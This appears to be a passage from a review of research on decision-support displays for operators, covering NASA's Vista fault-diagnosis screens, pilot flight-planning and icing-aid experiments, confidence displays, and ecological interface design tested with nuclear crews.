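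Reading also takes time, so Horvitz and Barry define a net value (NEVRI) in which the utilities depend on t(E), the time needed to review the readings shown. Suppose that, if there is a leak, each second of delay lowers the value of shutting the valve by 3 points. If the extra readings take 10 seconds to review, shutting the valve is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54, and the net value of showing them falls from 32 to 14. If they take more than about 18 seconds, shutting the valve is no longer the better choice, so the net value is zero. Ideally, the software would search all combinations of readings for the one with the highest net value. In practice, it could compare a few prepared panels or add one item at a time.

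### Allowing for the operator's own judgement

EVRI assumes that the operator would draw the same conclusions as the model from the same readings. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) drops that assumption and uses the probability that the operator will choose each action Aᵢ:

EVDI = Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | E, e) Σⱼ u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(E + e)) p(Hⱼ | F) − Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | E) Σⱼ u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(E)) p(Hⱼ | F).

If a trainee would shut the valve only half the time after seeing the extra readings, and never without them, showing the readings is worth 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 40 − 40 = 16, before subtracting for the time spent reading them.

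Predicting what the trainee would do is difficult. Expert trainers built models of trainees' beliefs by starting with the full network and removing the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. Horvitz and Barry report that these models behaved like users at some level of training, but give no figures. Inferring actions from those beliefs required a further guess, because people do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility. Horvitz and Barry thought EVRI more suitable for live operations, where experts made the decisions, and EVDI more promising for training.

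### When the model is wrong

Both measures score the operator's choice using the model's own probabilities, p(Hⱼ | F). Suppose the designers overlooked one way a leak can develop, and the network attributes the resulting odd readings to a faulty sensor. It puts the chance of a leak at 5%, when a better model would put it at 60%. At 5%, leaving the valve open is worth 95 and shutting it 61. If the operator is assumed to share the model's probabilities, the odd readings will not change the decision, so their EVRI is zero, which gives no reason to display them. But the readings are actually worth 32 to an operator who would recognize the leak.

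EVDI can give an even worse result. Suppose the model of the operator correctly predicts that someone who sees the odd readings will suspect a leak and shut the valve. The software then calculates the value of showing the readings as 61 − 95 = −34, and so treats them as harmful even though they are evidence of its own mistake. If the sensor were faulty, hiding its reading would be right, because the reading could mislead a trainee into interrupting a burn. The calculation cannot distinguish the two situations because it has no other source of probabilities.

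A fault missing from the model is especially hard to catch. Barry and colleagues assumed that all possible engine faults were known in advance, so the network divided all the probability among the listed faults and a normal engine. An unlisted fault would appear as a listed fault or a normal engine. The freeze could make this worse by keeping a wrong diagnosis on the screen after it briefly passed the upper threshold, even if later readings contradicted it.

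Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, analyse the same problem in people. In one example, a patient believes that colds rarely clear up quickly without medicine. She tracks how fast she recovers with medicine but not without it, so she never collects the data that would prove her wrong. They find that people tend to keep making errors that neglect a relevant factor, and more often notice errors that make them track too many distinctions. People can still discover a mistake by accident when data they track for another reason contradict their belief. The argument is mathematical and concerns human attention, but it suggests that operators need some readings on the screen that the model did not select.

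Horvitz and Barry recognized part of the problem and were looking for ways to account for incomplete or inaccurate models. They wanted the software to estimate how confident it was in a diagnosis and when a person was likely to understand the situation better than it did. They had no method for either estimate.

### Filtering without hiding the evidence

Showing everything is not a safe alternative, because it can also hide evidence that operators have no time to find. At Three Mile Island, about 100 alarms in a few minutes did not help the crew. Horvitz and Barry cite older psychology experiments in which people could hold only five to nine items in mind at once, and only two when there were many distractions. The old fixed screen was also selective. Somebody had decided years earlier what it would show, and it normally left out trends, which can help to reveal a failed sensor.

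Experiments with experienced operators suggest that filtering can work if operators can still access the filtered information. In *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) asked 27 experienced US Navy users to monitor a crowded simulated airspace. Software dimmed the symbols of aircraft that it rated less threatening but left them on the screen. The dimming improved the timeliness of users' responses to threats by 25% and had very little effect on which aircraft they considered threatening. Users also spot-checked the software's ratings, which they could do because the dimmed aircraft were still visible.

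O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, tested six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators in a full plant simulator. The strongest filter removed about 75% of alarms from the main display. In some trials the operators could call up the filtered alarms on request, and in others a separate low-priority list showed them all the time. The operators preferred to have the filtered alarms hidden, but wanted to be able to retrieve them to check what was happening. Performance differed little between designs, and every crew handled every disturbance. Across the 16 scenarios, the operators identified no important information that the filter had removed. This is reassuring about those filtering rules, but the experiment therefore could not show what happens when a filter removes an important alarm. O'Hara and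 colleagues warn that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance.

The most useful safeguard is probably a fixed set of raw readings that the model can add to but never remove. Horvitz and Barry describe a similar arrangement, with a stable core display and extra panels that appear when they might change the decision. For the valve, the core could be both helium pressures and their recent trends. Engineers should choose these readings without relying on the fault model, or the core will have the same gaps as the model. Highlighting readings in colour is also safer than removing the others, and Horvitz and Barry call highlighting the more conservative use of their measures. However, it still draws attention away from readings the model rates as unimportant.

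Vista let controllers override every automatic choice and open any display from a menu. This manual access is necessary, but it is a weaker safeguard because an operator who sees a plausible diagnosis has little reason to look for contrary readings. Showing how well the diagnosis fits the readings can give the operator a reason to look, much as a power grid display can show the mismatch between a state estimate and the measurements. If no fault on the list would make the current readings likely, the screen should display that fact before the ranking. A frozen diagnosis should show when it stopped updating and appear beside live readings.

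Layout can also reduce the need for filtering. Woods, Patterson and Roth argue in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload* that designers should organize data before selecting from them, so that the display shows how events and readings relate. When two pressures from the same tank are drawn side by side, operators can see a disagreement at a glance, without any calculation of its value.

### What NASA used and what it tested

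The formulas came after the version that entered service, and NASA controllers did not have a display governed by them in 1993.

| Version | How it chose what to show | Status in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Vista-I | Expanded a panel when the probability of normal operation fell below a threshold | Laboratory prototype, reviewed by the propulsion team |
| Vista-II | Switched between summary and detailed displays at set thresholds | In service at Mission Control since 1993 |
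| Vista-III | Used EVRI to highlight important readings in colour | Prototype, with flight certification expected within a year |

Horvitz and Barry were still exploring the use of EVRI to open extra panels or resize them. It is unclear whether Vista-III ever entered service.

There is little evidence from operators. Horvitz and colleagues report that the propulsion team received the first prototype with enthusiasm, and Horvitz and Barry report the same of experts and trainees who saw later versions. Barry and colleagues add that the surveyed probabilities and utilities worked extremely well in rigorous tests of Vista-II, but they do not describe the tests. None of the three papers compares controllers with and without the software, or measures their speed, accuracy or situation awareness. The papers therefore show that a control room could use computed fault probabilities in operation, but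 not that the probabilities improved decisions. Other researchers later measured how operators in a simulated chemical plant performed with a probabilistic fault model.

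## Flight planning and icing experiments: recommendations against information

The Vista papers left open whether a display that compares possible actions improves decisions. Other aviation researchers tested this by giving professional pilots different versions of an aid. Some versions supplied information and others recommended an action, and the experiments included cases in which the advice was poor.

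### Three versions of a flight planner

An airliner may have to change its route in flight because of a storm, a mechanical fault or a medical emergency. The pilots plan the change with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and track flights from an operations centre. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested an experimental planning program on 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. One monitor showed a map with routes, current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other showed the fuel, time and turbulence for up to four routes.

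Ten pilots used each version of the program:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the program found the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both tools, but it also proposed a route at the start of each case, assuming that the pilot would accept no turbulence and no precipitation.

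All three were what-if displays with the same weather data. The pilots practised for about an hour and a half and then thought aloud while solving four cases, always in the same order. The numbers in the table are pilots out of ten.

| Flight and behaviour | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland: took the program's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Portland: worked out routes both north and south | 4 | 0 | 0 |
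| Oakland: worked out routes both north and south | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cheyenne: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque: took the northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Albuquerque: worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### When the program's route was good

On the flight from Portland, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The program's route stayed close to the storm as it turned back towards the destination. Six of the ten sketching pilots stayed farther north, while nearly all the other pilots took the program's route. The difference was significant (p < 0.004). Layton and colleagues considered both choices reasonable, but the pilots had reached them in different ways.

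Pilots who sketched their routes had to build them one leg at a time. To choose the next navigation point near the storm, they zoomed in and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north. Of the 20 pilots who could get a complete route from the program, 18 looked at it on the national map and accepted it without examining the choice of leg near the storm. The researchers had not predicted this difference for this flight, and acknowledged that they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as those 18 pilots had.

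The program helped on the flight from Oakland. The southern end of the storm looked smaller, but a route around it met headwinds. Four pilots in the sketching group went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind display. Nine pilots in the constraints group and all ten in the automatic group went north (p < 0.044). The program included the wind in its calculations whether or not the pilot checked it.

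### The route between two storms

The flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio tested the effect of a poor proposal. The weather was scattered over a large area, and some storms reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The automatic version proposed an eastern route that passed between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Thunderstorms in that region can grow quickly, so the gap might have closed. A western route was clearly better, although it crossed some moderate turbulence.

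The program chose the eastern route because it treated the forecast as certain. Suppose that the eastern flight takes 120 minutes if the gap stays open and 200 if it closes and the crew has to turn back, while the western flight takes 130 minutes either way. If q is the chance that the gap closes, the expected time for the eastern flight is

120 + 80q minutes.

A program that treats the forecast as certain sets q to zero and recommends the eastern route. But the western route is quicker on average once q exceeds 12.5%, even ignoring the danger of being caught between the storms. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a proposal can meet every limit the pilot has set and still leave out the most important risk.

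Four of the ten pilots using the automatic version accepted the eastern route. Three pilots using the constraints version also chose it, which they could get by asking for no turbulence and no precipitation, and one sketching pilot drew it himself. Layton and colleagues stress that a system design induced 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. This overstates the effect of the proposal, because 10% of the sketching pilots chose the same route without one. With groups this small, a gap at least as large as 1 in 10 against 4 in 10 would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the versions made no difference (Fisher's exact test). The Portland result is much stronger statistical evidence that the program changed pilots' choices, but none of the choices there was bad.

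The comments that pilots made while working also suggest that the proposal mattered. Several pilots in the automatic condition first looked at the proposed eastern route. They then worked out a western one and rejected it only because of moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. Since they had found no other plausible route, they took the eastern one by default. They did not examine it as closely, and they showed no sign of considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

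Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, so these pilots were not accepting the proposal blindly. Raees and Papangelis would count the pilots' choice as over-reliance. Layton and colleagues objected to stopping at that label because it does not explain how the pilots went wrong, and so does not help a designer. Telling the pilots to consider alternatives would probably not have helped, because most of the group had already done so. They needed to test the proposed route as rigorously as they tested its rival.

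The fixed order of the cases may have contributed. The program had offered good routes on the first two flights, so pilots in the automatic group had some reason to trust it by the third. On the last flight, from Albuquerque, the direction of the detour was partly a matter of judgement. The northern route was three minutes shorter, but the storm was drifting towards it, and a third of the pilots went south for safety. The three groups did not differ significantly.

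### The same experiment with dispatchers

A NASA report with nearly the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They call software brittle when it fails in situations that its designers did not anticipate or that they deliberately simplified. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person.

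Smith and colleagues concluded that this safeguard is weaker when the computer offers a suggestion early in the person's own analysis. An early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the solutions, and a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The person and the program are then no longer independent checks. Suppose that each would miss a danger 10% of the time. Both would miss it 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if the person always followed the program.

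Withholding all suggestions would not solve the problem. One pilot who sketched routes without suggestions detoured around the whole storm system from Cheyenne and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route required. Layton and colleagues proposed that the program show the best route in each direction, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. They did not test this proposal in the experiment, and they warned that pilots might still fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one. TenneT later adopted a related idea for sets of alternative grid plans.

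### Status and command displays for icing

The pilots planning routes had several minutes for each decision, but icing can leave much less time. Ice on the wing can make it stall, meaning it loses lift, and the pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tail can make the tail stall, which pushes the nose down, and the pilot should then pull the nose up and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other can make it worse.

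*Presenting in-flight icing information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2002) describes an ice management system that engineers were developing to help pilots detect, diagnose and respond to in-flight icing. The designers had to choose between a status display, which shows the condition, such as ice on the tail, and a command display, which shows what to do about it. In the four-stage scheme of automation, the status display performs information analysis and the command display performs decision selection.

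*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared displays that recommend actions (command displays) with displays that only give information (status displays). Of the 27 pilots, nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied the accuracy of the aid and how familiar the icing condition was.

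Accurate information from either display improved performance. Inaccurate information from either made performance worse than having no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who reads "ice on tail" still has to work out the response, a step that a command removes, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it should. The aid's errors may have done more harm in unfamiliar conditions because the pilots had less knowledge with which to question it.

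Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid can be assumed to be perfectly reliable. That may be too strict, because the better choice depends on how often the aid is wrong and what each error costs. Suppose that unaided pilots respond correctly 70% of the time, and that the displays have these invented success rates:

| Display | Aid correct | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
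| Status | 90% | 55% |
| Command | 95% | 35% |

If the aid is correct with probability r, the success rate is 0.55 + 0.35r with the status display and 0.35 + 0.60r with the command display. The status display is better than no aid when r exceeds 43%, and the command display is better than no aid when r exceeds 58%. The command display is better than the status display only when r exceeds 80%. If commands are no more effective than status information when the aid is right, the status display is better at any reliability below 100%. The calculation treats all failures alike, but an aid that is usually right may fail mainly in severe or unfamiliar icing, where mistakes are most dangerous.

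Outside the cockpit, too, wrong recommendations have done more harm than wrong information. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 participants a simulated military targeting task. When the automation was fairly reliable, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only supplied information. When it was less reliable, both kinds of support impaired performance. Complacency is one possible reason, but the comparison also suggests that a status display can mislead people with a wrong diagnosis even when it leaves the decision to them.

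Information can also improve decisions without a recommendation. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web-based experiment in which 230 pilots chose routes using different graphical icing displays. Every graphical display led to better decisions than the existing text reports. The result concerns route choices, which pilots make earlier and with more time than they have when recovering from a stall.

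### Overall reliability and confidence in the present case

Pilots who know that an icing aid is right 70% of the time must still judge whether to follow its current advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of the aid's confidence in its current assessment. The aid used a neural network to detect icing and advise pilots how to respond. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw a continually updated trend display of its current and past confidence.

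The pilots with the trend had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. A pilot who has responded to the wrong kind of icing may still have time to recover by reversing that response, and a fall in the displayed confidence gives the pilot a reason to doubt the diagnosis before the aircraft stalls.

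An invented example shows why a single reliability figure has so little value in this situation. Suppose that 50 of 100 icing encounters are ordinary and the aid is right in 95% of them, while the other 50 are unusual and it is right in 45%. Its overall reliability is 70%. Suppose also that pilots on their own are right 65% of the time in both kinds of encounter. Pilots who know only the overall figure do best by always following the aid, and are right 70 times. If the display correctly shows high confidence in the ordinary encounters and low confidence in the unusual ones, pilots can follow the aid when its confidence is high and rely on themselves when it is low, and are right 80 times.

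The overall figure in this example is perfectly calibrated, since the aid is right exactly 70% of the time. But the figure is the same every time, so it cannot help a pilot decide when to follow the aid. A useful confidence display also has to separate cases where the aid is likely to be right from cases where it is likely to be wrong.

Both groups in the experiment had the aid, so the comparison does not show how well the pilots would have done without it. The display combined a current confidence level with a trend, so the difference in stalls does not show which one helped. The trend may matter most when conditions are changing. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, likewise argue that people need to adjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information.

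Results from other tasks are mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which a confidence percentage had limited effects on reliance when people also knew the model's stated accuracy. It also cites Lim and Dey (2011), who found that showing high uncertainty in a model's inputs could significantly reduce confidence and trust in the system. That reduction is an improvement only if people then rely on the system more appropriately.

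### When the confidence estimate is wrong

A confidence estimate is another model output, with its own assumptions. A neural network may report high confidence under conditions unlike any in its training data. The flight planner would have had the same problem if it had reported confidence based only on its route search. It could have reported full confidence that the eastern route was the shortest one that met the limits, regardless of whether the forecast was accurate.

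The table continues the icing example. Pilots follow the aid when the display shows high confidence and otherwise use their own judgement.

| Confidence shown to pilots | Correct responses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None; pilots always follow the aid | 70 |
| High in all ordinary encounters, low in all unusual ones | 80 |
| Also high in 20 of the unusual encounters | 76 |
| High in a random half of encounters | 67.5 |
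| Low in ordinary encounters, high in unusual ones | 55 |

An imperfect confidence display can still be useful. With 20 unusual encounters wrongly marked as high confidence, pilots still do better than those who always follow the aid, but the aid is right in only about 81% of the encounters marked as high confidence, compared with 95% when the marking is accurate. If the confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the display makes performance slightly worse, because it leads pilots to reject good advice as often as bad. The case in the last row is the most dangerous, because the display falsely reassures pilots when they most need to think for themselves.

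Designers can test for this by grouping past advice by the confidence shown and counting how often it was right in each group. They need to check rare conditions separately, because a few dozen errors may barely change the overall results when there are thousands of ordinary cases. As with Vista, people also need evidence from outside the model, such as the aircraft's response to the controls.

Confidence displays also require people to judge the aid while they are dealing with the problem. Storath and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, asked pilots about a possible aid for diversions, in which a flight lands somewhere other than its planned destination. The pilots wanted guaranteed trustworthiness and refused to calibrate their trust during an emergency. No designer can guarantee that a model will always be right, but the pilots' objection is reasonable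 if it means that crews should learn the aid's weaknesses in training instead of working them out from a percentage during an emergency.

### Comments on the operator's own plan

In critiquing, the person makes a plan first and the computer then comments on it. For the Oakland flight, a critiquing program could have told a pilot who had sketched the southern route that the route had headwinds and would take eight minutes longer. The pilot would have kept the habit of looking closely at the weather and also learned what he had missed.

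*Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) tested this approach in hospital laboratory work. A program monitored medical technologists as they worked out which antibodies were in a patient's blood, and it commented when it detected a likely mistake. Technologists who received the comments made fewer errors than those who used the same program without them. The task resembles fault diagnosis in a control room because people rule out possible causes one by one, but the technologists were not dealing with a process that changed while they worked.

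Critiquing a pilot's plan has an advantage over recommending one when the model leaves something out. The flight planner treated the forecast as certain, so it would not have criticized the eastern route from Cheyenne. It would have failed to correct the one sketching pilot who chose that route, but it also would not have suggested the route to the nine who chose another. A program with an incomplete model can also criticize a good plan, such as a longer route chosen to stay clear of a storm. Its comment should therefore give the reason for the criticism, such as "12 minutes longer if the forecast is correct".

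Another problem is that people may take the absence of criticism as approval, as FirstEnergy's operators did with the absence of alarms. A critiquing program should display what it has checked, such as fuel, wind and forecast storms, and what it has not, such as storms that differ from the forecast. People may also learn to make a quick rough plan and wait for the program to correct it, which would remove most of the benefit of critiquing.

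The approach needs time and a plan that the program can read, so it suits a dispatcher rerouting a flight or a grid operator preparing for the evening peak better than a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall. It also gives researchers the user's initial judgement, which some measures of appropriate reliance require.

### Support before the decision

Designers can also help people gather information before they have a plan. The pilots Storath and colleagues consulted seemed to prefer an unobtrusive aid that supported their situation awareness over one that proposed and ranked airports when a diversion became necessary. This was early feedback on design concepts, and it does not show that pilots would make better decisions with the aid they preferred.

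*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) made a similar comparison with 32 professional pilots in realistic diversion scenarios. One form of support recommended airports, and the other continuously helped pilots assess their options during the flight, before they had to divert. Continuous support helped pilots reason forward from the situation to a decision and think beyond the system's limits. Pilots decided faster when they had both forms of support, although recommendations could also disrupt their forward reasoning. These results support the earlier finding that timing matters, but they count against removing recommendations altogether. Pilots may be able to use a recommendation as a check if they already understand their options, but may build their whole analysis around it if they see it first.

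Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, add that people in airline operations work differently depending on the context, especially the time available, so one form of support will not suit every situation. A display might help operators compare alternatives during quiet periods and give a short command only when seconds matter and engineers have tested the aid for that emergency. The switch between the two would have to be predictable, or operators would not know how much they were expected to check.

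### From cockpits to control rooms

Everyone in the flight planning and icing experiments was a pilot, except for 27 dispatchers, whose job is the closest to that of control room operators. Huang, Nneji and Cummings analysed dispatchers' tasks in a large operations centre. They describe dispatchers as dealing with many other parties, and their workload as affecting how well the whole airline runs. Grid operators also supervise many things at once, use forecasts and coordinate by telephone. The finding that an early proposal can shape people's assessment of the situation may well carry over to grid operators, because experienced professionals in two different jobs took part and the task was similar.

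The icing results probably apply to a narrower set of control room tasks, because they concern one person with direct control of a machine and little time to act. A grid operator has a comparable task when a line has tripped and another may follow within minutes, but not when preparing for a forecast overload two hours away. Control room operators also use the same software for years, whereas the flight planning pilots had only an afternoon's worth of practice and four cases. Long use could teach operators a tool's weaknesses or lead them to stop checking its output.

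Records from working dispatch centres do not yet show which happens. Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the route changes suggested by the Flyways software during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The dispatchers did not accept every suggestion, but they could have reached the same rate by choosing at random. To find out whether they accepted the right suggestions, the airline would have to compare the accepted and rejected ones with the weather and traffic that followed.

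## Nuclear plant displays that show the process and the automation

Operators of a power station or chemical plant can check a model's prediction independently, unlike the pilots who accepted a poor route between two storms and had only the program's own forecast to judge it by. Water and heat obey conservation laws even when equipment fails, so operators can test the prediction against a display that shows these laws at work. Researchers have tried such displays with licensed nuclear operators. They have also studied displays that show what the automation is doing, because an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it.

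### Designing for events that nobody anticipated

Most events operators handle are routine, and designers have prepared a procedure or an automatic response for many of the rarer ones. Occasionally an event is new to both, and the operators have to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, which traced the errors involved to unfamiliar situations that designers had not, or could not have, foreseen.

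Vicente and Rasmussen's ecological interface design bases a display on how the plant works. In a healthy plant, certain quantities stand in fixed relationships. If a pipe connects two tanks, for example, the water that leaves the first has to arrive in the second. A fault breaks at least one of these relationships. Nobody knows in advance which one, so the display should show every relationship that matters for the plant's goals, with all the variables involved. A broken relationship can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, although it does not identify the fault. Designers usually work instead from a list of possible events and display what an operator would need to diagnose each one, which cannot cover an event missing from the list. NASA's Vista was similarly limited to choosing among the faults its designers had listed.

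Designers find these relationships by describing the same plant at five levels, which together form the abstraction hierarchy. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) applies the hierarchy to a simulated system in which two pumps feed two heated reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while supplying enough water from each.

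| Level | What it describes | The 40°C reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Supply enough water at 40°C |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass and energy | Water and heat coming in, stored and going out |
| Generalized function | The processes that produce those flows | Supplying, heating and storing water |
| Physical function | The equipment and its settings | Pumps, valves, heater and reservoir |
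| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | Layout of the pipes and valves |

Moving up the table explains why a piece of equipment exists, and moving down explains how the plant achieves a purpose. A television repairer can use the same logic, first establishing that the power supply has failed and then examining only the parts connected to it. The effects of a fault spread up the table. A leak starts as damage to the reservoir, disrupts water storage and then the mass balance, and finally threatens the supply. Ordinary plant diagrams mainly show pipes, pumps and valves, so operators have to work out the upper levels in their heads.

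Ecological interface design also covers how to draw this information. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but those answers varied more than ten times as much as the answers by eye because some were badly wrong. When a display shows one number for each sensor, operators have to do arithmetic. Vicente and Rasmussen compare using such a display to tying a shoe with robot arms while watching 15 meters that give the positions of the laces, arms and shoe. They recommend graphics that let operators see relationships directly. Operators should still have the detail they need to reason through an unfamiliar problem, since perception is not always better than analysis.

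### Checking a prediction against a tank

Suppose that water flows into a tank at 12 litres per second and out at 9. The tank has a floor area of 5 square metres, the water is 2.00 metres deep, and the tank overflows at 2.50 metres. These figures are invented, but the level of any straight-sided tank has to follow

rate of change of level = (inflow − outflow) / floor area.

Here the tank gains 3 litres per second, so the level should rise by 3.6 centimetres a minute. If the flows stay the same, the level will reach 2.36 metres in ten minutes and the tank will overflow in about 14.

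A designer can show this equation by drawing the inflow as a bar along the top of the tank and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, both starting from the same side and on the same scale. A line joins the ends of the bars. It is vertical when the flows are equal and leans when they differ. When inflow exceeds outflow, a greater lean means the level should be rising faster. An arrow beside the tank shows how fast the measured level is changing. The operator can see whether the line and the arrow agree without doing the calculation.

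Suppose a predictive model forecasts a level of 2.10 metres in ten minutes. To reach that level, the tank would have to gain an average of only 0.83 litres per second, not 3. The forecast must therefore include a change in the flows or be based on a wrong reading. It may include an automatic valve opening the outlet further, in which case the operator can check whether the valve is available. If nobody has planned any such action, the forecast is probably wrong, and the operator has less than a quarter of an hour to prevent an overflow. The operator can check a risk indicator in the same way. A "2% chance of overflow within 15 minutes" should look suspicious if the flows would fill the tank in 14 minutes.

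The balance can also reveal a fault before any alarm sounds. Suppose the measured level is rising by only 1.2 centimetres a minute. The tank is then gaining 1 litre per second, but it should be gaining 3 according to the flow meters. That leaves 2 litres per second unaccounted for, although no reading has crossed a limit. A model that extrapolated the level alone would even show that the danger of overflow had fallen.

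Either water is escaping or a flow meter is wrong, and the tank's temperature can help the operator tell which. Suppose the incoming water is at 10°C, the tank is at 40°C, and a heater of about 1.5 megawatts balances an inflow of 12 litres per second. If the inflow meter reads too high and only 10 litres per second are coming in, the tank will start to warm by about a third of a degree a minute. If 12 litres per second are coming in and 2 are leaking out, the temperature will stay at 40°C, because the escaping water takes its heat with it. It would also stay at 40°C if the outflow meter read 2 litres per second too low. So if the temperature is steady, the operator can stop suspecting the inflow meter but still has to send someone to look for a leak.

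This check can miss small leaks. If each flow meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 litres per second and the errors are independent, the difference between the meters has a standard deviation of about 0.28. A gap of 2 litres per second is then obvious, but a leak of 0.3 could easily be mistaken for meter error. The check also assumes that the tank holds only liquid water up to the measured level, which is false if the water boils, as it did at Three Mile Island.

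Operators also depend on the designer to have chosen the right relationships. Vicente and Rasmussen say of such displays that "you have to trust the designer". If a shoelace breaks, its tension becomes important, but none of the 15 meters measures tension. They answer that conservation of mass and energy holds in any fault, so a display of these balances always gives operators information they can use. This is an advantage over a model trained on past data. They also argue that designers can decide by analysis what a display should contain, and need experiments only to decide how to present it. That seems too strong, since they acknowledge that operators may overlook or misread available information, and only a test with operators can show whether displaying a balance helps them.

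### Licensed crews in the Halden simulator

Most early tests of ecological displays took place in laboratories, often with students. Lau and Jamieson warned in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* that a lack of realistic studies might stop conservative industries such as nuclear power from adopting the method, while many plants were modernizing their control rooms. Researchers from two Canadian universities and the Halden Reactor Project in Norway therefore tested ecological displays in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire plant. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) report how well the operators performed in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*.

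Six crews came from the plant that the simulator reproduced. Each consisted of a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, so the results concern six people. Each crew used three sets of displays:

- The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and equipment.
- The advanced displays added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings.
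- The ecological displays showed balances of mass and energy, among other things. Operators still used traditional displays for systems that the new ones did not cover.

All three types of display used the same alarms and controls. The crews had six hours of training on the first day and another hour on the second, and then worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in only three of the scenarios. Every crew used each type of display once with procedures and once without.

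The researchers divided each scenario at the first alarm. For the five to ten minutes before it, the operators monitored a plant in which something had begun to go wrong. They then dealt with the disturbance for 30 to 40 minutes. Experts had listed in advance what good operators would do in each scenario, and one expert watched the crews and gave up to three points for each item. The operators also rated how difficult the work was.

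The ecological displays had a marked advantage before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Elsewhere the differences were negligible. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. The result is encouraging for risk indicators, which are also meant to help operators before an alarm. But the experiment tested displays of the plant's present state and did not include a predictive model.

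Lau and colleagues had predicted that the ecological displays would be better overall, and especially in the scenarios without procedures. Neither the overall difference between displays (p = 0.41) nor the change in that difference between the two types of scenario (p = 0.19) was significant. The advantage they did find disappeared after the first alarm, even though the operators still had an unfamiliar problem to solve. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then operators spent more of their time carrying out actions, for which all the displays offered the same controls. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

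The researchers also adjusted the scores for the operators' ratings of difficulty, so the scores are not a plain comparison of performance. One item on the rating scale covered ambiguous displays and missing information. A better display should make the work feel easier, so the adjustment may have removed part of its benefit. The expert who awarded the points watched the operators at work and presumably knew which displays they were using. The operators had years of experience with their own plant's panels and only seven hours of training on the new displays, which makes an advantage for the new displays more impressive.

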